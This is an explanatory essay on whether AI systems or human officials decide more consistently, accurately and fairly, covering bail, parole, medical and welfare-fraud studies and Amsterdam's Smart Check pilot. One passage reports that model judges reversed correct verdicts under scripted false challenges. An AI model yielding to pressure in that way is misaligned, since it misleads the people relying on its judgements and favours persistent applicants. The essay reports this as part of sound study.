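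That conclusion holds only if the cases before and after a break are alike. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that they were not. The parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, usually came last. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that scheduling could still produce much of the decline. Favourable rulings take longer, so if a judge avoids starting long cases just before lunch, the cases heard then will mostly end in refusal.

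Hunger may have some effect, but the study can't separate it from the effect of how cases were scheduled. A better test is a disturbance that nobody schedules cases around. The University of Chicago podcast cites an analysis of 1.5 million judicial decisions, in which judges were harsher in the days after the local football team lost.

### Whether AI removes noise

"Algorithms eliminate noise", Sunstein writes. This is true of a fixed formula, which gives the same score whenever someone enters the same facts, and of most trained screening models until their owner retrains them. Caseworkers can still introduce noise by recording the same facts differently. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book Sunstein wrote with Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, objects that they treat machine learning too much like traditional programming, in which a person writes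 the rules.

Language models are much less predictable. They normally choose each word partly at random, and a parameter called *temperature* controls how much. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely word, but its answers can still vary, perhaps because different servers round numbers differently. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three 2024 models at this setting, asking each of them 500 questions 20 times in identical words. The questions were drawn from appeals that had split the judges. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 per cent. This is a strict test, since one different answer in 20 counts as a conflict.

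Newer models still give inconsistent verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at a temperature of zero. It changed its verdict at least once on a fifth of the prompts, though the same chatbot won overall every time. An overall score can therefore be stable while individual results are not, which matters a lot if each result decides someone's benefit claim.

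*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as spotting toxic messages, using examples likely to be difficult. The models changed 2 to 9 per cent of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a question, added a meaningless string of characters or reversed the order of two arguments. They changed 25 to 71 per cent in response to scripted challenges, such as a false claim that three reviewers disagreed. Most of these changes made a correct verdict wrong. A benefits office that let applicants argue with such a model might favour those who persist.

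AI answers can also vary with the wording of a question and with updates to the model. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites research in which small changes of wording produced markedly different answers to legal questions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7 per cent in March and 98.5 per cent in April on a test of rules with nested exceptions, under the same model name. Despite the improvement, two people with identical cases a month apart could have received different answers.

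An audit of a language model should repeat each case, reword it without changing the facts, and rerun it after every update. If offices use different models, the audit should also compare the models' decisions. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, pairs of models agreed on only 70 to 79 per cent of the hard appeals.

### Models and professionals on the same cases

Posner and Saran repeated an experiment in which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 US federal judges an invented car-accident case. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped the injured passenger's damages for pain and similar harms at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow her the full $750,000. The case had eight versions, which differed in where the crash happened, which state's court was hearing it, and whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic.

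The judges reached the answer the experimenters considered legally correct 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 received each version 25 times and reached that answer in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, and six other models scored between 50 and 92 per cent.

On identical papers, GPT-5 was perfectly consistent and the judges were not. But the judges' 52 per cent measures how often they gave the expected answer, not how noisy their decisions were. GPT-4.1 behaved consistently and still scored 50 per cent, because it was always right when the case was in South Dakota and always wrong when it was in Wyoming. In one version of the case, only 18 per cent of the judges gave the expected answer, so more than four in five agreed with one another. Overall, 69 per cent chose Nebraska law, though it was the expected answer for only 54 per cent. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges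 thought it unjust to cap a badly injured woman's damages, and a shared leaning of that kind is closer to bias than to noise.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already considered. The judges were more likely to side with a sympathetic defendant, though sympathy had no legal relevance. GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, much as law students had.

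Doctors also disagree about identical material. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently judged the same 50 AI responses. Their agreement scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. All four AI models that judged the responses were more lenient than the stricter clinician, so agreement among the models would not have shown that they were right. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models came closer to expert panels' scores than a second human panel did, but the second human panel rescored only 30 cases, while the comparison with the models covered 300 diagnoses.

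### When disagreement is legitimate

Noise means unwanted variation, so someone has to decide which variation is unwanted. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* asks why lenient judges, rather than average ones, should count as noisy. *The Judge Variable* (2025) criticises research on predicting court decisions for assuming that differences between judges are flaws to remove.

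The law sometimes permits more than one answer. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived, but Posner and Saran think it allows other answers. One judge chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and the passenger's treatment all happened there. If that was a permissible reading, the judge made no error, and GPT-5's advantage is smaller than the scores suggest.

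Other apparent disagreements come from incomplete records. Manchanda and colleagues examined a sample of the bail decisions that no simple rule could explain. Each involved a clerical error, charges outside the county, or details that the magistrate had discussed but that were missing from the database. An analyst who saw only the database might have called these decisions arbitrary.

Contradicting oneself on identical facts is harder to defend. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, a legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers from models and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently each time. But courts don't let judges settle even evenly balanced cases by chance. The same paper recounts that Virginia's highest court removed a judge after he decided a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

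An auditor can investigate disagreements by asking caseworkers for their reasons. Suppose two caseworkers differ over whether a separated couple still share a household. If one has seen a lease that the other hasn't, the office needs better files. If both know the same facts and give reasons the law allows, the disagreement is legitimate, though the claimant's payment still depends on which caseworker decides her claim. The office could write a stricter rule, such as treating separate leases as proof of separate households. Its caseworkers would then agree more often but would sometimes agree on the wrong answer, as when a couple keep two leases and live in one flat.

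## Comparing errors when some outcomes are never seen

Besides consistency, a regulator needs to know how often people and the AI system each reach the right answer. This is easiest to measure when somebody eventually learns the right answer in every case.

### Statistical and expert prediction

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl call a prediction *clinical* when a person thinks informally about the facts of a case, sometimes after talking to colleagues. They call it *mechanical* when a fixed procedure, such as an equation, combines the facts.

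*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did better in no more than 5 per cent, according to Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The choice of method therefore made little difference in roughly half to two-thirds of the studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found only a modest advantage for statistical methods.

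These results make it risky to assume that experts will improve on a formula when both have the same facts. But a caseworker who takes over from a banned model can also phone the claimant or ask for a missing document. If she has time to do this, she may do better than the studies suggest.

A formula's advantage over untrained people can be small too. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, with 400 people recruited online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. A court that replaced COMPAS with people who predicted this well would make three more mistakes per 100 defendants. Judges have more experience than these participants and see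 more than a short description, so the experiment is weak evidence about how judges would do.

Researchers now test language models in much the same way, and GPT-5 outscored 61 federal judges on an invented car-accident case. In medical tests, the answer key often comes from other doctors, which can hide an AI system's advantage. Suppose a panel reads 90 per cent of scans correctly, an AI system reads 95 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each scan is marked either "cancer" or "no cancer", the AI will match the panel on 86 per cent of them. A doctor who made exactly the same mistakes as the panel would match it on every scan.

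### Selective labels

Biopsies show more reliably who has cancer, but doctors usually order one only when they suspect it. Hospitals therefore have no biopsy results for the patients doctors sent home, including any whose cancer an AI system would have caught. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which an outcome is known only for cases decided one way.

Bail is the standard example, because only released defendants can miss a court date. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) examines about 569,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 72 per cent of the defendants, and 15 per cent of those released missed court. Nobody knows how many of the other 159,000 would have missed court if released. The rate would probably have been above 15 per cent, because 79 per cent of the jailed defendants had missed court before, compared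 with 41 per cent of those released.

An analyst can adjust for past absences, which are in the data, but judges also rely on facts the data leave out. Manchanda and colleagues found a form on which a Texas magistrate had noted that a man dragged his wife, dropped her so that she hit her head, and punched her again when she stood up. The database had no measure of how violent an assault was, so this case looked much like milder ones.

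Missing outcomes can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose ten defendants have identical records. A judge releases eight and jails the two who told her they planned to leave the state. All eight come back to court. An analyst who assumes that the other two would also have come back will credit an algorithm for releasing them, when they would have fled.

### Two judges with similar cases

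If a court assigns cases at random, differences between judges can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants, and a "failure" is a released defendant who misses court.

| | Released | Jailed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 10 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 80 | 20 | 12 |

In the last row, an algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released. All 90 were free, so the analyst can look up what those 10 did. If 6 of them missed court, jailing all 10 would have left 12 failures among 80 people, three fewer than the strict judge, who also released 80. This method is called *contraction*.

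The strict judge's extra caution prevented three failures, whereas jailing 10 of the 90 at random would have prevented two on average. The algorithm needs to find more than three to beat her.

In caseloads of 100, though, a gap of three failures could easily be due to chance, so researchers need thousands of cases. The method also can't test an algorithm that would release any of the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. The 12 failures also depend partly on the lenient judge, who had already removed those 10 defendants, perhaps using facts that the algorithm lacks. The example therefore supports giving the strict judge's extra decisions to an algorithm, but it doesn't show what would happen if the algorithm made every decision.

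### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Of about 1.46 million cases, 758,027 involved a decision about release before trial. The rest mostly ended at the first hearing or never reached that decision.

The researchers trained a machine-learning model on defendants whom judges had released, and used it to rank other defendants by risk. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate what people jailed by strict judges would have done from the behaviour of similar people released by lenient judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, reports that for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers simulated several possibilities, depending on how much the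 judges' unrecorded information mattered.

If the model chose whom to jail, the simulated crime rate fell by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the number jailed fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court. In Rambachan and Ludwig's slightly smaller sample, reductions of that size would mean about 15,000 fewer defendants missing court over five years, or about 67,000 fewer people jailed. A city could choose a mixture of the two reductions, but it couldn't have both in full.

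The simulation depends on what judges are trying to achieve. New York's judges were supposed to consider whether a defendant would return to court, but some may also have wanted to prevent violence or to treat racial groups equally. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both possibilities. Violent crime fell along with every other category, and the gains were possible even while reducing racial disparities. They couldn't check for aims that the data didn't record, such as keeping a single parent out of jail. A judge who released that parent despite a high risk of a missed hearing would appear to have made a mistake.

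The simulation also assumes that the court always follows the model. Actual judges would override some of its recommendations, which could make outcomes better or worse. If judges mostly ignore a tool, banning it would lose little of the simulated gain, because they weren't achieving that gain anyway.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 15 of them miss court. An algorithm would also release 80, but it would jail 10 of the people she released and free 10 of those she jailed. Six of the 10 it would jail missed court, so its total would be 9 plus the number of newly freed people who would miss court. That number is unknown because the judge jailed them. The estimates below are invented.

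| Method | What it assumes | Failures among the 10 | Algorithm's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate from released people with similar records | The judge knew nothing relevant that the data lack | 3 | 12 |
| Use the results of a more lenient judge | The two judges' cases are alike, and the lenient judge released people like these 10 | 4 | 13 |
| Set bounds with a limit | Unrecorded facts can double the risk in similar records, but no more | 3 to 6 | 12 to 15 |
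| Set bounds without a limit | Nothing | 0 to 10 | 9 to 19 |

Extrapolation gives a single number, but it fails if judges use what they see in court. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) says judges probably do, and that estimates which ignore this may be "badly biased".

Results from other judges are more trustworthy, but they only cover people whom the most lenient judge would release. For everyone else, an analyst has to extrapolate again. In the earlier example, releasing 80 people led to 15 failures and releasing 90 led to 18, so a straight line gives 21 failures if everyone is released. That implies only 3 failures among the 10 people whom neither judge would release, the same rate as in the group that only the lenient judge released. If judges jail the riskiest people first, the rate among those last 10 should be higher. *Measuring Racial Discrimination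 in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses differences between judges to estimate the average risk of all New York defendants, including those in jail.

Bounds replace the single estimate with a range. With no limit on the effect of unrecorded facts, the algorithm could have from six fewer failures than the judge to four more. If those facts can at most double the risk, the algorithm does no worse than the judge. If they can triple it, its total could reach 18 failures and the comparison is undecided again. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends publishing such ranges, with limits based on knowledge of the field. One way to choose a limit would be to read a sample of court files and see how often the judge relied on facts missing from the database.

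Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, showed how to narrow the range without further assumptions. Suppose the regulator also counts it as an error to jail someone who would have come to court. The judge then makes between 15 and 35 errors and the algorithm between 13 and 33. Comparing these ranges suggests that the algorithm could make anywhere from 22 fewer errors than the judge to 18 more. But there are 10 people whom both would jail, and whatever those people would have done adds the same number of errors to both totals. Leaving them out narrows the difference to between 12 fewer errors and 8 more.

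They tried this on about 48,000 records of patients whom doctors had considered for a programme for people at high risk. The doctors had seen an algorithm's risk score and met the patients. The researchers compared the doctors' decisions with enrolling people by the algorithm's prediction alone. The data didn't identify the doctors, so the researchers couldn't compare lenient ones with strict ones. Instead they assumed a limit on how far unrecorded facts could change a patient's odds of enrolment. With a limit of two, a patient whose record implied even odds could have had true odds anywhere from 1:2 to 2:1.

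The algorithm alone did worse than the doctors with the algorithm. A smaller share of its rejections were correct in every group except white patients under 65. The older method, which calculates the two ranges separately, could establish a difference only for patients aged 65 and over. The algorithm alone also had a higher expected loss when the researchers counted turning away a sick patient as ten times worse than enrolling a healthy one. They used a synthetic copy of the records, made to protect privacy, and don't regard the result as a verdict on the real programme. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that human judgment only adds error to a good score.

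### Whether the judges had good reasons

Judges who disagree with an algorithm may have information it lacks, or they may weigh errors differently. Rambachan and Ludwig looked for decisions in New York that neither reason could explain. Suppose a judge frees a group of defendants with worrying records, and 40 per cent miss court. She also jails a group with good records, and the results of more lenient judges show that at most 20 per cent would have missed court. Freeing people from the second group instead of the first would have reduced missed court dates without jailing more people. If she cares equally about needless jailing in both groups, no private information can justify her choices.

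At least 20 per cent of the 25 busiest judges, who each heard at least 5,000 cases, made systematic mistakes of this kind. They treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. The largest mistakes all involved the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth of defendants, and every judge passed the test for defendants in the middle of the risk range. A regulator who accepted these results might allow an algorithm to advise only on clear cases and leave the rest to judges.

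The test assumes that judges' preferences depend only on recorded facts, such as a defendant's age or the seriousness of the charge. If judges are more reluctant to jail married defendants, and married defendants miss court at a different rate than others, some of these apparent mistakes could be deliberate.

Rambachan and Ludwig then simulated replacing the judges who had failed the test with a statistical rule. The rule did better at most of the values they tried for the harm of jailing someone needlessly. At middle values, from 0.3 to 0.8 on their scale, it did no better or did worse. They compared the worst result consistent with the data for the rule with the worst for the judges, so the rule might still do better in practice, but the data aren't enough to establish that. Their conclusion is more cautious than the one Kleinberg and colleagues drew from the same arrests. New York changed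 its bail law in 2019, so both studies describe an older system.

### When the evidence is too weak to decide

A fixed rule causes a different gap in the data. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a tool called the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for each arrested person and warns the judge about possible violence if the total is four or more. Everyone with four points gets the warning, so there is no record of what happens when someone with four points doesn't get it.

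In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues searched for better rules using 1,891 cases from the county. They accepted a new rule only if it did at least as well as the old one under the worst assumptions that fitted the data. They could safely classify more people as low risk when they gave violent crime a low enough weight, but the method kept the existing scores when the weight was high. It also kept the tool's overall advice on bail, because the data were too noisy to support a change.

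"Safe" here means no worse than the current rule, so the current rule stays in place whenever the evidence is unclear. An equally cautious regulator whose baseline is judges deciding without the tool could use the same weak evidence to keep the tool out. It would help to state which policy is the default.

A regulator may also be able to demand a better algorithm instead of a ban. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the *fairness-accuracy frontier* in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm with the same inputs is more accurate for one of two groups, or fairer between them, without being worse on another of these measures. They measure accuracy by counting wrong decisions and fairness by statistical parity. Parity depends only on whom the algorithm selects, so a regulator can calculate it without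 any outcomes.

Their method checks whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, it constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be. Locating the whole frontier exactly requires assuming that people with the same recorded attributes have the same risk whether or not their outcomes are visible. The October draft does not yet apply the method to real data. The frontier includes only algorithms, so a person with extra information might do better than any of them.

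Sometimes an agency can collect the missing outcomes. In the invented benefits office, the model passed 9,000 claims, of which 200 were wrong, but the office would know this only if someone had checked them. Investigating a random 900 would turn up about 20 wrong claims, which implies about 200 in total, give or take 80 or 90 by chance. If checks are expensive, the office could start with the most informative ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a way to rank unseen cases by how much each check would reduce uncertainty about the worst losses, relative to its cost.

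### Arrests, costs and other proxies

Even a complete set of outcomes can measure the wrong thing. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) list *proxies*, outcomes that stand in for what decision-makers care about: rearrest for reoffending, the cost of care for medical need, and a supervisor's review for job performance.

Suppose 1,000 released defendants live in each of two neighbourhoods, and 200 in each commit another crime. Police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so they make 100 arrests in the first and 50 in the second. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. A judge who treats both neighbourhoods alike is right about crime, but she will score worse than the model if predictions are checked against arrests. Using arrests as a proxy for crime therefore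 distorts the comparison as well as the model, because it favours an algorithm trained to predict arrests over a judge who was trying to predict crime.

*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) uses convictions instead, to avoid counting people the police wrongly arrested. Its authors accept that this misses undetected crimes and those that never lead to a conviction. Using convictions also doesn't remove the effect of uneven policing. If police arrest 100 people in one neighbourhood and 50 in the other, and courts convict 60 per cent of each group, there will be 60 convictions in the first and 30 in the second, so the first will still look twice as risky.

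The share of judges found to make systematic mistakes can depend heavily on which outcomes are counted. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted rearrests as well as missed court dates, that share rose from at least 20 per cent to at least 64 per cent. Some of those judges may have been poor at predicting crime, while others may have been following their instructions to consider whether the defendant would return to court.

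Medical costs are misleading in another way, because the decision can change them. *Ground(less) Truth* points out that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise her costs while improving her health. A model that treats high costs as a sign of need could then rate her as sicker even though her health has improved.

The benefits office also has to choose a proxy. If it counts a claim as wrong whenever an investigator says so, it includes the investigators' mistakes. If it counts only findings that a tribunal upheld, it leaves out every claimant who owed money and repaid it without appealing.

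## Comparing bias between groups

Whichever outcome an office counts, the total doesn't show which groups bear the errors. Evidence that an AI system treats one group worse supports restricting it only if the replacement process does better on the same measure. For example, Försäkringskassan's model over-selected women, but switching it off helps them only if the agency's new checks wrongly single out fewer women.

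Comparing the gap between groups isn't enough either. Suppose a model wrongly flags 6 per cent of migrants and 3 per cent of everyone else, while caseworkers wrongly flag 8 per cent and 7 per cent. Banning the model would narrow the gap from three percentage points to one, but more migrants would face a pointless investigation.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took the unusual step of testing its caseworkers for bias, as well as the model it built to screen welfare applications. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were already choosing which applications to investigate, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, so being wrongly flagged is a real burden.

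The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the applications it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check scored each application using 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

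The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in this data. Staff had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

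### Four measures of disparity

Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | What it means | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among people whose applications don't warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
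| Share of group wrongly flagged | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

At these rates, the model would flag 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants are worse off on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants are worse off on the fourth because a flag against a Dutch applicant is more likely to be a mistake.

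The measures disagree because the two groups had different shares of applications that warranted investigation. The published figures imply about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. Because of this difference, a larger share of the model's flags were right for non-Dutch applicants. The 47 and 60 per cent figures are far higher than caseworkers' usual flag rate, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be taken as forecasts for ordinary applicants.

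A formula connects the measures:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *c*

where *p* is the share of a group's applications that warrant investigation, *d* is the false discovery rate, and *c* is the share of those problem applications that the model catches. If *p* differs between two groups and the model makes some wrong flags, then *d*, *c* and the false positive rate can't all be equal. Suppose Amsterdam had insisted on equal false positive rates and equal false discovery rates. A model that caught half of the problem applications from Dutch people could then have caught only 30 per cent of those from non-Dutch people.

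Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A perfect model would have flagged 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch, which would have narrowed the gap in flag rates and closed the other three gaps. The tradeoff applies to models that can't be made more accurate.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate put too much weight on efficiency. But the share wrongly flagged can be low even when the model flags every application without problems. If 90 of 100 applications from a group have problems and the model flags all of the other ten, it has wrongly flagged only 10 per cent of the group.

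The measures also need different data. An office can calculate flag rates without investigating anyone. It has to find out which flags were correct to calculate the false discovery rate or the share wrongly flagged. The false positive rate also requires checking people it didn't flag, which brings back the problem of selective labels.

### The first test and the reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

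Caseworkers were also biased, but against different groups, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were. The city then had good grounds for not using the model, because it had compared both processes on the measure it cared about.

The developers changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Suppose staff found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones. Counting each of those 60 as five-sixths of a case, and each of the other 40 non-Western cases as one and a quarter, gives 50 with problems and 50 without. Reversing the weights for Western cases gives the same totals. Problems are then equally common in both groups' training data, which gives the model less basis for treating facts associated with nationality as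 warning signs.

This *reweighting* nearly eliminated the difference in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's tests, the model also seemed about 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked, also grew substantially.

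Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off. A council representing welfare recipients wanted the experiment stopped, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the city went ahead with a pilot from June to August 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, dates the pilot from April to July. The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. An enforcement officer checked each flagged application before anyone began a full investigation, and staff could still refer applications that the model had passed.

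This time, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Investigations mostly increased, and they were about as likely to find a problem as before. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because the model had learned from cases where problems were far more common. Raising it would have meant fewer investigations but wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias.

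The model was now biased against the same groups that caseworkers had treated worse, so the city needed to know which was more biased. It couldn't find out, because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' initial screening. Officers still checked the flags, but they knew what the model had recommended, so their decisions couldn't show whom caseworkers would have picked on their own.

Without that comparison, even the model's basic performance is in dispute. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. It calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

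The pilot may have been too small to establish whether the model was biased. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. If the rate for women was 22 per cent higher, the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same 22 per cent difference.

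Letting caseworkers screen a random half of the applications would have preserved the comparison, but the pilot would have had to run much longer. If caseworkers flagged 7 per cent of 800 applicants and half of those flags were wrong, there would be only 28 mistakes to break down by sex and nationality. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months. At the same pace, that would have produced about 110 caseworker mistakes, still too few to detect a modest difference between groups.

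In November 2023, the alderman Rutger Groot Wassink stopped the pilot. De Koning explained that the city couldn't say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating. The city had evidence that its caseworkers didn't meet this demanding standard either. The work had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Screening went back to the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told reporters, "It is a decision to go back to the analog process". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The evidence supports withholding the first model but doesn't establish that abandoning the second one made screening fairer.

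### Judges and an algorithm in New York

Arnold and colleagues made a better comparison in bail decisions, applying one measure to judges and to an algorithm on the same cases. They studied 595,186 New York City cases handled by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. After adjustment for the court and time of the hearing, the judges' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Some of that gap could reflect differences in the likelihood of misconduct, the researchers' term for missing court or being arrested again. They therefore wanted to compare defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

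Suppose, for example, that judges release 78 of 100 white defendants and 69 of 100 Black defendants. Of those released, 15 white and 18 Black defendants commit misconduct. The researchers estimate that 30 of the 100 white and 40 of the 100 Black defendants would have done so if everyone had been released.

| | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, of all defendants | 78 of 100 (78%) | 69 of 100 (69%) | 9 points |
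| Released, of those who would behave | 63 of 70 (90%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 5 points |
| Released, of those who would commit misconduct | 15 of 30 (50%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 5 points |

Five of the nine points remain when people who would behave alike are compared. The researchers count this as discrimination whether it comes from prejudice, from generalising about race, or from relying on facts associated with race.

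The courts rotated judges between shifts, so Arnold and colleagues could use differences between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They extended the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, and estimated average misconduct rates of 34.6 per cent for white defendants and 43.6 per cent for Black defendants.

On those estimates, discrimination accounted for 4.2 of the 6.8 points. Two other ways of extending the trend gave 5.4 points. For the gap to disappear, the true rate for Black defendants would have to be 51.6 per cent, well above any of the estimates. Closing the gap would have meant releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

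Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied the same measure to a machine-learning model that predicted misconduct without using race. When they set it to release as many people as the judges had, the gap between white and Black defendants who would behave alike was 7.9 points. A simpler statistical model had a gap of 6.7 points. On this measure, a court switching from the machine-learning model back to its judges would have cut the disparity by almost half.

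The result again depends on the measure. The published estimates imply that the model would have released about 65 per cent of the white defendants who would commit misconduct, but only 49 per cent of the Black defendants who would. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. A regulator mainly worried about jailing harmless people would therefore have weaker evidence against the model than the 7.9 points suggest. The result is also specific to the models studied. Kleinberg and colleagues, using arrests from the same city, found that an algorithm could help a court reduce both crime and racial disparities.

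### Finding bias in software and in people

Investigators can run a model on the same applicant twice, changing one fact, and see whether the score changes. Reporters who obtained Smart Check did something similar by inventing a welfare applicant. Amsterdam also ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on both versions of the model, using three sets of data and eight ways of dividing the applicants.

A caseworker is harder to test than a model, since she may remember the first file or behave differently in a test. She may keep no record of why she let an application through, and she may handle too few cases to reveal a pattern. Invented files also can't reproduce a decision made face to face. A model's owner could test for bias in an afternoon, while the New York researchers needed hundreds of thousands of cases and a suitable rota to measure it.

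Averages can also hide differences between people. Arnold and colleagues estimated that about 87 per cent of the judges discriminated against Black defendants, but the amount varied widely, with a standard deviation between judges of 3.7 points, nearly as large as the average gap. Replacing a single model, whose disparity can be measured, with many people can therefore introduce dozens of different disparities that nobody has measured.

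About six weeks before the pilot ended, Amsterdam's leaders agreed with the local court of audit that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. Their letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), also called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary.

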